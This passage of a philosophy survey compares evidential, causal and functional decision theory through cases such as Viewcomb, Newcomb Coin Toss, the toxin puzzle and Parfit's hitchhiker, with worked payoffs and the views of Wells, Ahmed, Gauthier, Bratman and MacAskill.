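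The argument requires P(e) to be the same in both sums. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this requirement as act-state independence, meaning that the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the states. The theorem also requires dynamic consistency and some conditions on her initial probabilities. In Viewcomb, act-state independence fails for the evidentialist. Her probability that the box is full is 0.9 if she takes one box without looking, and 0.1 if she looks and takes both. Even if the predictor were only 60% reliable, looking would be worth $401,000 to her and not looking $600,000.

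An agent who would still take only one box after looking has no reason to pay to avoid looking. Wells calls such an agent an "insane theorist", since everyone agrees that someone who sees that the opaque box is empty should take the $1,000 as well. *Functional Decision Theory* nevertheless recommends one-boxing when both boxes are visibly full. It holds that a good reasoner can ignore information, so an agent who has to avoid it must be deciding badly.

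Causalists cannot use Viewcomb to ask evidentialists why they aren't rich, because evidentialists who pay a small fee still end up far richer than causalists.

### A coin, a light and a forecast

To find a case where evidentialists end up poorer, Wells devised Newcomb Coin Toss, in which a coin toss determines what is in a single box. If the coin landed heads, the box contains a cheque for $6,000, and if it landed tails, a bill for $4,000, which the agent must pay. She can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Taking it for free is worth ½ × 6,000 − ½ × 4,000 = $1,000, and buying it is worth $3,000 less, or −$2,000.

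After someone has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy it, and then sets a light.

| | Predictor foresaw taking it for free | Predictor foresaw buying it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box contains the cheque | On | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Box contains the bill | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |

She can look at the light for free before she decides, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the predictor is never wrong.

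Suppose she looks and the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor foresaw that, and the light is on for a buyer only when the box contains the cheque. So buying brings her $3,000 for certain. If she takes the box for free, the probability of a cheque is 2/3, because the light is then always on when the box contains a cheque and on half the time when it contains a bill. Taking it for free is therefore worth 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000, or about $2,667, so an evidentialist buys.

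If the light is off, a box she takes for free certainly contains the bill, so she loses $4,000. A box she buys has a 1/3 probability of containing a cheque, so the expected value of buying is 1/3 × 3,000 − 2/3 × 7,000, or about −$3,667. This is the smaller expected loss, so an evidentialist buys again.

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
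| Before looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Buying is better news in each of the first two rows but much worse news overall. The light is on for only a quarter of buyers, compared with three-quarters of people who take the box for free. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, and Newcomb's problem is another instance of it.

An evidentialist who thinks ahead knows that if she looks, she will buy the box, which is worth −$2,000. If she pays the $2,000 fee not to look, she will take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 before the fee and −$1,000 after it. So she pays, and loses $1,000 on average. For a causalist, taking the box for free is $3,000 better than buying it whatever the box contains, and seeing the light does not change that. She looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

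At these prices, the predictor has to be right about 97% of the time for an evidentialist to buy. A less accurate predictor would be enough if the box and the fee both cost less.

### Equal opportunities

Wells thinks that a "Why ain'cha rich?" argument is sound only if the people it compares had the same opportunities. They did not in Newcomb's problem or in his blue-eyes case. They do in Newcomb Coin Toss, where the coin lands before the predictor does anything and the predictor controls only a light, so half of the evidentialists and half of the causalists get a cheque. A two-boxer who envies a one-boxer wishes she had been given the one-boxer's box, but not that she had made the one-boxer's choice, whereas the evidentialist who loses $1,000 envies the causalist because of the causalist's choice. In 1981, David Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could turn the one-boxers' taunt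 about their poverty back on them, and concluded that there was none.

The evidentialist would do just as well if she could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, but the causalist does well without such a commitment.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed replies that Wells has not described any decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though evidentialists also typically have better opportunities. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) explains the objection in terms of the two agents' different starting beliefs. The evidentialist expects to buy the box if she looks at the light, and the causalist expects not to, so they face different first choices. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential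 Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that Wells's agents face different decision problems.

The gap closes if we consider each choice separately and hold beliefs fixed. A causalist who was sure she would buy after looking would also pay the $2,000, and an evidentialist who was sure she would take the box for free would not pay it. Among people who have seen the light on, buyers average $3,000 and the others $2,667, but only because every buyer has a cheque in the box and a third of the others have a bill.

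This defends each of the evidentialist's choices, but it does not explain away her loss over the two together. She believes that she would buy because she follows EDT and knows that she does, so it is not just bad luck that her belief differs from the causalist's. Weatherson adds that the same objection would defeat the original argument against CDT, since two-boxers believe that the opaque box is empty and one-boxers believe that it is full. This is awkward for Ahmed, who has called the original argument strong. Ahmed also says that in another case causalists have equal opportunities and end up poorer. Gallow's three-box case already suggests this, so comparing agents with equal opportunities does not clearly favour either theory.

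Ahmed has also attacked the appeal to opportunities directly. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts willingly, but another person would have made her do the same thing if he had foreseen that she would choose otherwise. Ahmed interprets such cases as Newcomb problems. He argues that anyone who excuses two-boxers because they lacked opportunities must also say that certain opportunities are available in Frankfurt cases, which is disputed in the debate about free will.

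### A demon who guesses a coin

Weatherson's own example avoids the dispute about beliefs. A fair coin lands where the agent can see it and a demon cannot. She says "up" or "down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. Before the toss, he predicted almost infallibly what she would say after each result, and he uses that prediction to interpret her answer. If her answer tells him nothing, or surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

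| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, she says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say "up". After tails, an evidentialist reasons that if she says "down", the demon will have foreseen it and will work out that the coin landed tails, so she will get 44. If she says "up", he will have foreseen that too and will be guessing at random, so she can expect only 34. She therefore says "down", and averages 42 over heads and tails.

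A causalist who follows Gallow's theory considers how each answer would do under each prediction. After tails, "up" is worth 34 if the demon foresaw "up" and 40 if he foresaw "down", while "down" is worth 22 and 44 respectively. The total is higher for "up", so she says "up" whichever way the coin lands. The demon never learns anything from her, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

When the coin lands tails, both agents have the same beliefs about what they would have said after heads and what the demon expected then, so Ahmed's objection does not apply. But Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is false. If the prize of 400 were between 0 and 60 instead, evidentialists would be the richer group, although neither theory would change its advice. The theories disagree only about what to say after tails, and this prize is available only after heads. Comparing average wealth shows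 which theory would have been best to adopt before the coin landed. But EDT and CDT both tell an agent to choose at each point as she would if the tree began there, so Weatherson thinks that evidentialists cannot coherently judge theories by average wealth. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise denies that evidentialists' greater wealth in Newcomb's problem vindicates EDT, because their success does not generalise.

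The example also does not separate EDT from every version of CDT. Like EDT, some versions of CDT, including the best-equilibrium version that Schwarz favours, imply that she should say "down" after tails.

### Preferences that any news would reverse

A critic can object to the evidentialist's payments without comparing her wealth with anyone else's. In Viewcomb, she wants to take one box but knows that she will want both as soon as she finds out what the opaque box contains, whatever that is. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He makes this precise in a principle called Desire Reflection. Schwarz states it informally as the principle that if something is desirable given every answer to a question, it is also desirable without an answer. The principle allows foreseeable changes of taste, such as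 Ulysses's. Arntzenius argues that EDT violates it and that standard CDT does not.

*Desire Reflection* calls this surprising, because van Fraassen's Reflection, where it is plausible, implies a similar principle for desire: on the assumption that she will later value an act at x, an agent must value it at x now. An evidentialist in Viewcomb satisfies this principle. If she will later value two-boxing at $1,001,000, the box must be full, and on that assumption she values two-boxing at $1,001,000 now. Her ranking of the two acts still reverses, because before she knows what is in the box, she uses one set of probabilities to value one-boxing and another to value two-boxing. After she looks, she uses the same probabilities for both.

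Arntzenius also proposed a case in which evidentialists seem to lose money for this reason. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, the agent must bet either on the Yankees, risking $2 to win $1, or on the Red Sox, risking $1 to win $2. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. An evidentialist bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because that bet wins $2 rather than the $1 she would win on the Yankees, and loses $1 rather than $2. But before she hears the prediction, she values the Red Sox bet at −70 cents and the Yankees bet at 70 cents, so she would pay a small fee not to hear it.

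Wells shows that a causalist who thinks ahead would also pay to avoid the information. If she hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she can infer that the Red Sox will win, which makes her want to bet on them instead. She therefore cannot count on betting on the Yankees, and Arntzenius's case does not favour CDT. Newcomb Coin Toss does not have this instability, because a causalist prefers the free box whatever she expects to do.

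Foreseeable reversals can look strange even when nobody pays for anything. In the Switch Problem, from Wells, a predictor has used a coin to decide which of two boxes gets $100. He has also set a red switch and a green switch, each related to the contents and the forecast in much the same way as the light in Newcomb Coin Toss. Sue may look at one switch before she takes a box. If she follows EDT and the predictor is never wrong, she values the boxes as follows:

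| What Sue sees | Box A | Box B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red switch on | $100 | $67 |
| Red switch off | $33 | $0 |
| Green switch on | $67 | $100 |
| Green switch off | $0 | $33 |

Looking at the red switch will make her want box A, and looking at the green one will make her want box B, whether the switch is on or off. Before looking, she values each box and each look at $50, so EDT permits her to look at either switch. By choosing which switch to look at, she can therefore choose which box EDT will require her to take. CDT's advice may also change after she looks, but she can't foresee which box it will recommend, because that depends on the position of the switch.

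Wells imagines that Sue shares her winnings with a duplicate, Lu, who speaks another language. Sue looks at the red switch and Lu at the green one, and then they fight over which box to take. Both want the same money and reason the same way, and they knew before looking that they would fight and which side each would take. Wells concedes he has no proof that such manipulation is always irrational. The case is still a reason to doubt EDT, because a coin toss decided which box got the money, and neither woman has learned anything that would help her find it more often than guessing would.

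### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein think the evidentialist in Viewcomb has an excuse for paying, because the fee prevents a choice that she otherwise expects to make and now thinks is bad for her. They therefore constructed a case in which the payment does not protect any later choice.

John's captors toss a coin to decide whether to release him (heads) or torture him (tails). In each of two rounds they show him a light. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with probability 0.9 and otherwise red. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure the light will be red in any later round. His captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

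If he doesn't pay, he thinks torture is 90% likely. If he does pay, he may see red in both rounds, in which case the second red light adds no evidence and torture is still 90% likely. Or he may see green first and red second, in which case the two lights cancel out and torture is 50% likely. Since he can't tell which round he is in, paying brings the probability below 90%. In a version where the brightness of the light also varies, so that no two rounds look the same, it falls to about 87%. If he hates torture enough, then according to EDT he should pay.

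Paying does not affect the coin. It only makes John see red more often, so that each red light is less alarming. Before the first round he would have wanted not to pay, so he also violates his own plan, as Conitzer's evidentialist did in the coloured rooms. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that requiring acts to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's advice. Without that requirement, an evidentialist would find John's case harder to defend than Viewcomb, because she cannot say that people who pay end up better off.

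### Plans as conditionals

An evidentialist in Viewcomb seems dynamically inconsistent, but whether she is depends on how she values plans. EDT assigns values to propositions, so we must first decide which proposition a plan is. A natural choice is the disjunction of all the ways carrying it out could end. "Take one box whatever I see" is then the proposition that either the opaque box is full and she takes one box, or it is empty and she takes one box. This is equivalent to reading the "if" in a plan as the material conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. Rothfus proved in 2020 that an evidentialist who values plans this way is not dynamically consistent.

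Viewcomb can serve as an illustration. Suppose that the agent is going to look, and that she starts out equally likely to take one box or two. Her four plans have these values:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Value of the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one | Take one | $900,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $500,500 |
| Take both | Take one | $500,500 |
| Take both | Take both | $101,000 |

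The best plan is to take one box whatever she sees, but she will refuse to carry it out no matter what she sees. Huttegger and Rothfus explain that the news that she will follow a plan can be evidence about the world. One plan can therefore be better news than another even if the second has the better continuation after every possible discovery.

Rothfus also showed that an evidentialist's ranking of plans can change only when she learns something about the world, never as a result of her own moves. CDT has the opposite weakness in Newcomb Insurance, where the agent's own choice of boxes changes how she wants to bet.

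Huttegger and Rothfus repair EDT by reading the "if" in a plan as an indicative conditional, which concerns what to do if something is in fact the case. Their example is someone with low self-esteem who is sure a prestigious law firm will not offer her a job. If the firm did offer her one, she would conclude that the job was less grand than she thought and not worth taking. She may think that accepting would be good in the unlikely world where she gets an offer. But she should plan to decline if she actually receives one, because a plan has to fit the evidence she will have when she carries it out.

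Their proof uses two properties that the philosopher Richard Bradley attributes to such conditionals. Write S → a for "if S, I do a":

- Indicative Property: S → a is at least as desirable as S → b exactly when "S and a" is at least as desirable as "S and b".
- Additivity: if exactly one of several conditions must hold, the value of a plan with one conditional for each is the sum of the values of those conditionals.

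Neither Additivity nor the Indicative Property is sufficient alone, and the proof also assumes that the agent updates both her probabilities and her desirabilities by conditionalisation. Suppose a plan is the best available before she learns which condition holds. Additivity implies that each of its conditionals is the best available for its condition, since otherwise she could improve the plan by replacing that conditional alone. If one of them is "if S, then a", the Indicative Property implies that "S and a" is at least as desirable as "S and b" for every alternative b. Subtracting the desirability of S from both sides gives the desirabilities she will have after learning S, so she will still want to do a.

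In Viewcomb, the best plan for someone who is going to look is now to take both boxes whatever she sees, and she will carry it out. But she still expects to find the box empty if she looks, so she still prefers to pay and take one box unseen. The repair makes her plans match her later choices but does not change the $799,000 payment. An agent can therefore satisfy the definition of dynamic consistency and still pay to prevent her own next choice. An evidentialist may also find the repair hard to justify. Since "I will take one box whatever I see" would be excellent news, she has to explain why she should rank acts, but not plans, by their news value.

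### When a causalist refuses to look

Causalists can refuse free evidence too, as Patrick Maher showed in 1990. CDT obeys Good's theorem as long as looking is not evidence about the world. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) discusses a simplified version of Maher's case, in which looking is such evidence. A black box and a white box each contain a quarter. The agent can bet that the quarter in the black box is heads up, winning 50 cents if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. Before deciding, she may look in the white box. Professor Finkelstein has predicted whether she will look, and if he predicted that she would, he left the black box's quarter heads up.

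Suppose that he left it tails up otherwise, that his predictions are 90% reliable, and that the agent is evenly undecided about looking. Suppose also that the white box's quarter is only a weak clue to the other one. If she looks, she will give heads a probability of about 0.9 and bet, whatever she sees. If she doesn't look, she will give it 0.1 and decline. But a causalist who is still deciding whether to look ignores what looking would indicate. She gives heads a probability of 0.5, so she values the bet at

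½ × 50 − ½ × 100 = −25 cents.

She therefore doesn't look, and would pay up to 25 cents to keep the white box shut. Like the evidentialist in Viewcomb, she is protecting herself from a choice she will be happy with when she makes it. Wells accepts that refusing free evidence cannot decide between the two theories on its own.

Requiring acts to be ratifiable helps the causalist here. If she is confident that she will look, she already gives heads a probability of 0.9, so looking and then betting is worth 35 cents to her and not looking is worth nothing. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that looking at free evidence is always ratifiable under his assumptions. An agent who is confident of looking has already accounted for what looking indicates, so Good's argument applies to her new probabilities. A version of CDT that forbids only unratifiable acts will therefore never forbid her to look.

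It may still permit her to refuse. If she is confident that she won't look, she gives heads a probability of 0.1. Looking and then betting would then lose her 85 cents on average, so not looking is also ratifiable. If the quarter in the white box always matched the other one, she would have to look, because she could then choose to bet only when she was sure to win. Even if she were confident of not looking, she would value that option at 5 cents.

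Dziurosz-Serafinowicz assumes that choosing to decline the evidence gives the agent no information about the world. This cannot be true if choosing to look does give her information and she has only those two options, because her probability of heads must be an average of her probabilities given each option. But his proof that looking is ratifiable does not need this assumption. A more serious restriction is that her final choice must not be evidence about the world. The result therefore does not cover an agent who looks at something before she faces the Frustrater, or before she makes any other choice that someone has predicted.

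## The toxin puzzle and Parfit's hitchhiker

In Viewcomb, an evidentialist can pay to keep the opaque box closed. If both boxes are transparent from the start, she can't avoid seeing what is inside. The predictor expects her to take both, so she nearly always finds the larger box empty and ends up as poor as a causalist. The toxin puzzle and Parfit's hitchhiker have a similar structure without any boxes. In each, an agent benefits from intending to do something that would leave her worse off, or from someone's expecting her to do it, and she receives the benefit before the time comes to act.

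### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes an offer from an eccentric billionaire. He shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you intend at midnight tonight to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning. A brain scanner, which you trust, will detect whether you have the intention. The money will be in your account hours before the time for drinking, and you can keep it even if you change your mind and don't drink.

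You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, but the offer pays you for intending to drink the toxin, not for drinking it. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking will not change that. You will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You know this tonight and expect to act on your reasons, so you expect not to drink. Someone who expects not to drink the toxin does not intend to drink it. You also cannot form the intention now and plan to drop it after midnight, because that is a plan not to drink. Kavka notes that you would at most be intending to intend.

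The contract rules out the obvious tricks, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention. In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist can point to the record of past winners. Here nobody has had the offer before, so there is no record to give even an evidentialist a reason to drink.

Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than commands people can give themselves, so nobody can intend at will any more than believe at will. Rudy-Hiller (2019) observes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers usually agree that the puzzle reveals some constraint on forming intentions but disagree about what the constraint is. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, distinguishes two versions of one candidate. The weak version forbids an intention if you now believe that, when the time comes,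 you should reconsider and revise it. The strong version forbids it if you now believe that you should revise it if you reconsidered. The two versions differ for someone who would drink the toxin without reconsidering and would be right not to reconsider, though with a day of pain ahead, it is hard to see why she would be right.

Myopic Ulysses could plan to sail home because he did not predict his later choice. In the toxin puzzle, you correctly predict that you will not drink the toxin, so you cannot plan to drink it.

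Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that the puzzle still does not count against theories that recommend whatever is best at the time. If you can form the intention, these theories recommend doing so before midnight and dropping it afterwards, and following another theory would not make you richer. If the billionaire instead pays you based on a reliable prediction that you will drink, people who would drink tend to get the million, and people who would not tend to miss it.

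### The driver in the desert

Greene finds that structure in a story from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert, and the only other driver for miles stops. The man has no money with him but promises a reward when they reach his home. When he lies, a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He cares only about getting home and keeping his money, he will never see the driver again, and he cannot bind himself to pay.

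Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him and the reward is $1,000. The driver takes only people he expects to pay, and he is right 99% of the time about those who would pay and about those who would not. On average, the two kinds of hitchhiker get

- 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = $989,010 if they would pay;
- 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000 if they would not.

Yet once a hitchhiker is in town, both CDT and EDT tell him to keep the $1,000. Paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, and it gives him no evidence of the rescue, since he already knows about it. If he is rational by either theory's standards, and the driver can tell, he will probably die in the desert. Even if the driver is much less perceptive, people who would pay do better on average as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

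Writers on such cases differ on what the other party detects. For Parfit it is what the man believes he will do, and for Gauthier it is his disposition. In a story by John Broome, a wolf reads the intentions of a shepherd who wants to trade his best lamb for safe passage. Greene replies that beliefs, dispositions and intentions can all change on the way to town. The driver cares about them only as clues to whether the man will pay, so the man's problem is that the driver can predict him.

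This makes the case a transparent version of Newcomb's problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines Transparent Newcomb as Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, where the predictor has put in the million if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only one box on seeing the million.

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
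| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit, then the cost | Rescued, pays: $999,000 | Box full, leaves the $1,000: $1,000,000 |
| Benefit without the cost | Rescued, keeps the reward: $1,000,000 | Box full, takes both: $1,001,000 |
| No benefit | Left behind: $0 | Box empty, takes the $1,000: $1,000 |

Each amount on the left is $1,000 less than the corresponding amount on the right. The only other difference is that someone who finds the box empty still has to choose, though the choice is easy.

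Greene uses the comparison to argue against EDT, whose advice changes when the box is opened. Greene holds that a satisfactory theory must give the same advice whether the box is open or closed. CDT meets this requirement because it always recommends taking the $1,000, and functional decision theory (FDT) does because it always recommends leaving the money.

Although predictors who can see into closed boxes are rare, people often have to decide whether to trust someone, and Greene gives tenure, parole, marriage and security clearances as examples. The predictor can even be the agent herself. Suppose you can't face your usual four laps of the park, so you consider running only three. If you foresee that after three laps you will judge it best to run the fourth, the plan won't appeal to you and you will stay at home. You would have been better off if you were someone who would stop at three.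 Your earlier self is in the same position as the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and refuses the deal because your later self wouldn't keep it.

### Gauthier's test for keeping a plan

Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that you should drink the toxin. His argument begins with a story adapted from David Hume, in which two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. Both would do better if they helped each other. But the farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care what becomes of his neighbour. Once he has received help, returning it would only leave him worse off. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help him, so both harvest alone.

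An objector can say that the first farmer did as well as a rational person could. Gauthier answers that rationality is not a handicap like a weak back. What a person has reason to do depends on her aim, which he assumes for the sake of argument is that her life go as well as possible. A way of deliberating affects her life through the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. If only one of two ways of deliberating lets her give such assurances, and her life goes better when she can, then that way is the rational one. The objector might concede that she should make herself believe that returning the help is rational, but insist that the belief is false. Gauthier thinks this move is unnecessary if there is an account of rationality that doesn't defeat itself.

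On Gauthier's account, an agent who has made a commitment compares how she expects her life to go if she keeps it with how she expects it would have gone if she had made no such commitment. If keeping it is at least as good, she considers only acts that fit it. Otherwise, the commitment was foolish, and she may do whatever is now best.

The commitment is compared with making no commitment, even if a better one was possible. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 must still pay the $100, as long as she would rather buy the object at that price than go without it. Otherwise nobody could rely on an offer that the buyer might later think too generous. But someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise if the friend will hardly mind.

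A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so by this test you should drink. A rescue that costs $1,000 is better than no rescue, so the hitchhiker should pay. Gauthier adds that you would surely agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth set to release the toxin in the morning, if that would satisfy the billionaire. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same result without the uncomfortable night.

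However, the couch makes drinking unavoidable, whereas making up your mind leaves you with a choice in the morning. Gustafsson's reply to resolute choosers applies here too: by then, if you don't drink, you stay well and still keep the million. Gauthier is in a better position than the resolute agent at Raiffa's urn, because somebody is paying for resoluteness. The payment is a reason to want to be resolute, but Gauthier and the critics disagree about whether it is also a reason to drink.

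### Bratman on habits and regret

Michael Bratman also believes that plans can bind a rational person, but he would not drink the toxin. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 2009) starts from the fact that people settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in as they go, which helps them organise their lives and coordinate with others. Such plans would be of little use if people kept reconsidering them. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* traces much of their stability to habits of not reconsidering, which people mostly follow without deliberating. Someone with a good habit of this kind can rationally carry out a plan that she would have dropped if she had reconsidered it.

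Bratman limits this defence to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship. Once a person asks what to do now, the general usefulness of the habit doesn't mean she should stick to the plan. She is very likely to ask this when the vial is in front of her and the million is in the bank.

That limit seems to leave people with no defence against temptation, so Bratman adds a condition about regret. In one of his examples, someone who values both pleasant dinners and productive work afterwards resolves to drink only one glass of wine, knowing that at dinner she will think a second glass better. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), she must expect that at the plan's end she would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having failed to. Her resolution meets both parts of this condition. The plan to drink the toxin meets neither, because you would not be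 glad to have made yourself ill for nothing, and you would not regret a refusal that left you rich and well.

The condition explains why willpower seems admirable in the saver and perverse in the toxin drinker. Hinchman (2017) writes in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* that Bratman first defended the stability of plans as a practical need and later based the condition on an account of what gives an attitude the authority to represent the agent. Hinchman prefers to base it on self-trust, so the regret to avoid is regret at having trusted one's earlier self.

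But the condition doesn't help the hitchhiker. Once he is home, he won't regret keeping the $1,000. If he chooses as Bratman recommends and the driver can foresee it, he will probably never get home. Bratman's planner can resist temptation, but he can't assure others that he will do something if he will have no reason to do it when the time comes.

### What the driver's prediction tracked

FDT gives the hitchhiker a reason to pay that doesn't depend on any earlier commitment, so it also applies to people who learn of a prediction too late to make a plan. Greene points out that McClennen's resolute chooser takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if nobody warned him in advance. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. The driver's forecast tracked what the hitchhiker's procedure would produce in town, so the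 hitchhiker decides whether to pay as if he were settling the forecast too.

MacDermott and colleagues show how this differs from the other theories. Write U for utility, D for the agent's act, O for what she has observed, and R for her rule for turning observations into acts. "Do" means that something from outside sets a variable, so that its value says nothing about its usual causes. The theories then maximise

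- EDT: E(U given D = d, and O);
- CDT: E(U given do(D = d), and O);
- FDT: E(U given do(R = r)).

For the hitchhiker in town, O is the fact that the driver has brought him there. EDT and CDT hold that fact fixed, so paying costs $1,000 and gains him nothing. FDT does not. The rule affects both the forecast and the payment, so a rule of paying is worth $989,010 and a rule of not paying $10,000, as in the desert. MacDermott and colleagues observe that a version of CDT that chose among rules without conditioning on observations would also leave the $1,000 in the transparent box. FDT differs from CDT here because of this "updatelessness", which it shares with updateless decision theory, and not because of its unusual view of causation.

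FDT's advice about the toxin depends on how the scanner works. If the scanner in effect predicts whether you will drink, FDT recommends drinking. If it only detects a state that you can have at midnight and lose by morning, FDT permits you to lose it.

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill objected that FDT relies too heavily on this distinction. His objection also applies to Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose that most people with one accent pay and most people with another don't, and that the driver predicts by accent. The hitchhiker's choice doesn't determine his accent, so under FDT he should keep the money, however accurate the driver is. Now suppose the driver gradually refines his method until he is working through the hitchhiker's reasoning step by step. At some point FDT's recommendation must change, and it is hard to say what fact would determine where. The driver in Parfit's own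 case judges by a blush, which could fall on either side of that point.

### When a threat fails

Defenders of CDT can admit that the hitchhiker would be better off as someone who pays, while denying that this makes paying rational. Gibbard and Harper thought that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, the irrational will get rich, and David Lewis said much the same of one-boxers. Greene replies that the driver has no interest in anyone's rationality. A causalist who would feel terrible guilt if he kept the money has excellent reasons to pay, and the driver takes him. Greene is right about this, but it leaves open whether a man who would feel no guilt has any reason to pay.

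In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell uses the distinction between disposition and act to argue against Yudkowsky, who held that a rational person never envies another's mere choice. On Chappell's view, a two-boxer would like to have the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor fills the boxes and then take both boxes, but she doesn't envy the one-boxer's choice.

Chappell supports this with a variation on a story by Parfit. Everyone can see that Tom will carry out his threats, even when doing so harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, and Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore threats. Tom can see this and leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores him, and they both die. Joe was wise to take the pill, but it doesn't follow that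 ignoring the last threat was wise.

Gauthier once held that it was rational to act on a disposition if one could reasonably expect that having it would be best. Parfit (2001) reports that Gauthier later revised this principle to require that a person have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Joe's disposition is about to kill him, so the revised principle no longer implies that he should act on it, unless it has already benefited him more than dying will harm him. Parfit therefore turns to a disposition that once saved a person's life and will now end it. Acquiring it did make that person's life go better, since she would otherwise have died earlier, so the revised principle still implies that she should act on it and die.

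*Assure and Threaten* explains why threats are harder to keep rationally than assurances. When an assurance works, the agent gets what she wanted and must then give something up in return. She has to carry out a threat only if it fails, and by then she has gained nothing from making it.

In Gauthier's example, a farmer and his neighbour maintain a lane together. The neighbour proposes to stop, knowing that the farmer needs the lane and will maintain it alone. The farmer threatens to let it go to ruin. Suppose the lane is worth 10 to the farmer if they share the work, 6 if he does it all, and 0 if nobody does. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer with 0, whereas he would have had 6 if he had never made it, so by Gauthier's test he should back down. CDT and EDT give the same answer. Bratman's condition does too, because the farmer would not be glad to have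 ruined his own lane. But if the neighbour can foresee that the farmer will back down, the threat won't deter him.

*Devil's Bargains*, Lewis's essay on nuclear deterrence, lists ways out of such a paradox. Forming the intention to retaliate might be wrong, or retaliating might be right, for instance because the person who threatened it had staked his reputation on carrying it out. Neither solution helps a farmer whose only stake is the lane.

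Under FDT, the farmer may have to carry out the threat. Suppose the neighbour correctly predicts what the farmer would do 90% of the time. A farmer who would carry out the threat averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and one who would back down averages 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4. Carrying it out is therefore the better rule, even though it means ruining the lane in the one case in ten where the neighbour has misjudged him. In Joe's case, if he can recognise the glitch, and his response to it doesn't affect whether Tom threatens him at other times, FDT permits him to shine the shoes. If he can't tell the glitch from an ordinary threat, one rule has to cover both, and ignoring threats is the better rule only if glitches are rare enough.

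In MacAskill's best-known case against FDT, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. The left one is free, but she can see in it a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take the right box. FDT recommends the left box, since people who follow that rule save $100 and almost never find a bomb. A defender can reply that an agent who follows FDT will almost never face this choice, but this agent does face it, and she knows what each box will do to her. The hitchhiker in town also knows what each act will bring him, so anyone who uses FDT's reasoning to justify paying the driver needs to explain why the same reasoning fails in the bomb case. Gauthier can distinguish the two cases, because the hitchhiker who pays is still better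 off than if he had never been willing to pay, while the agent who burns is worse off than if she had been unwilling to take the left box.

Gauthier's test can prevent exchanges that both sides would expect to benefit from. Suppose a farmer can promise to return his neighbour's help. There is an 80% chance that the exchange will be worth 8 to him and a 20% chance that it will be worth nothing, compared with 5 if they work alone. The promise is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to make it. But if he is unlucky, keeping it will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so by Gauthier's test he should break it. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if they work alone. A promise that he keeps only when he is lucky is worth 8 to her on average, so she refuses, and both expect less than they would if he could be relied on to keep it.

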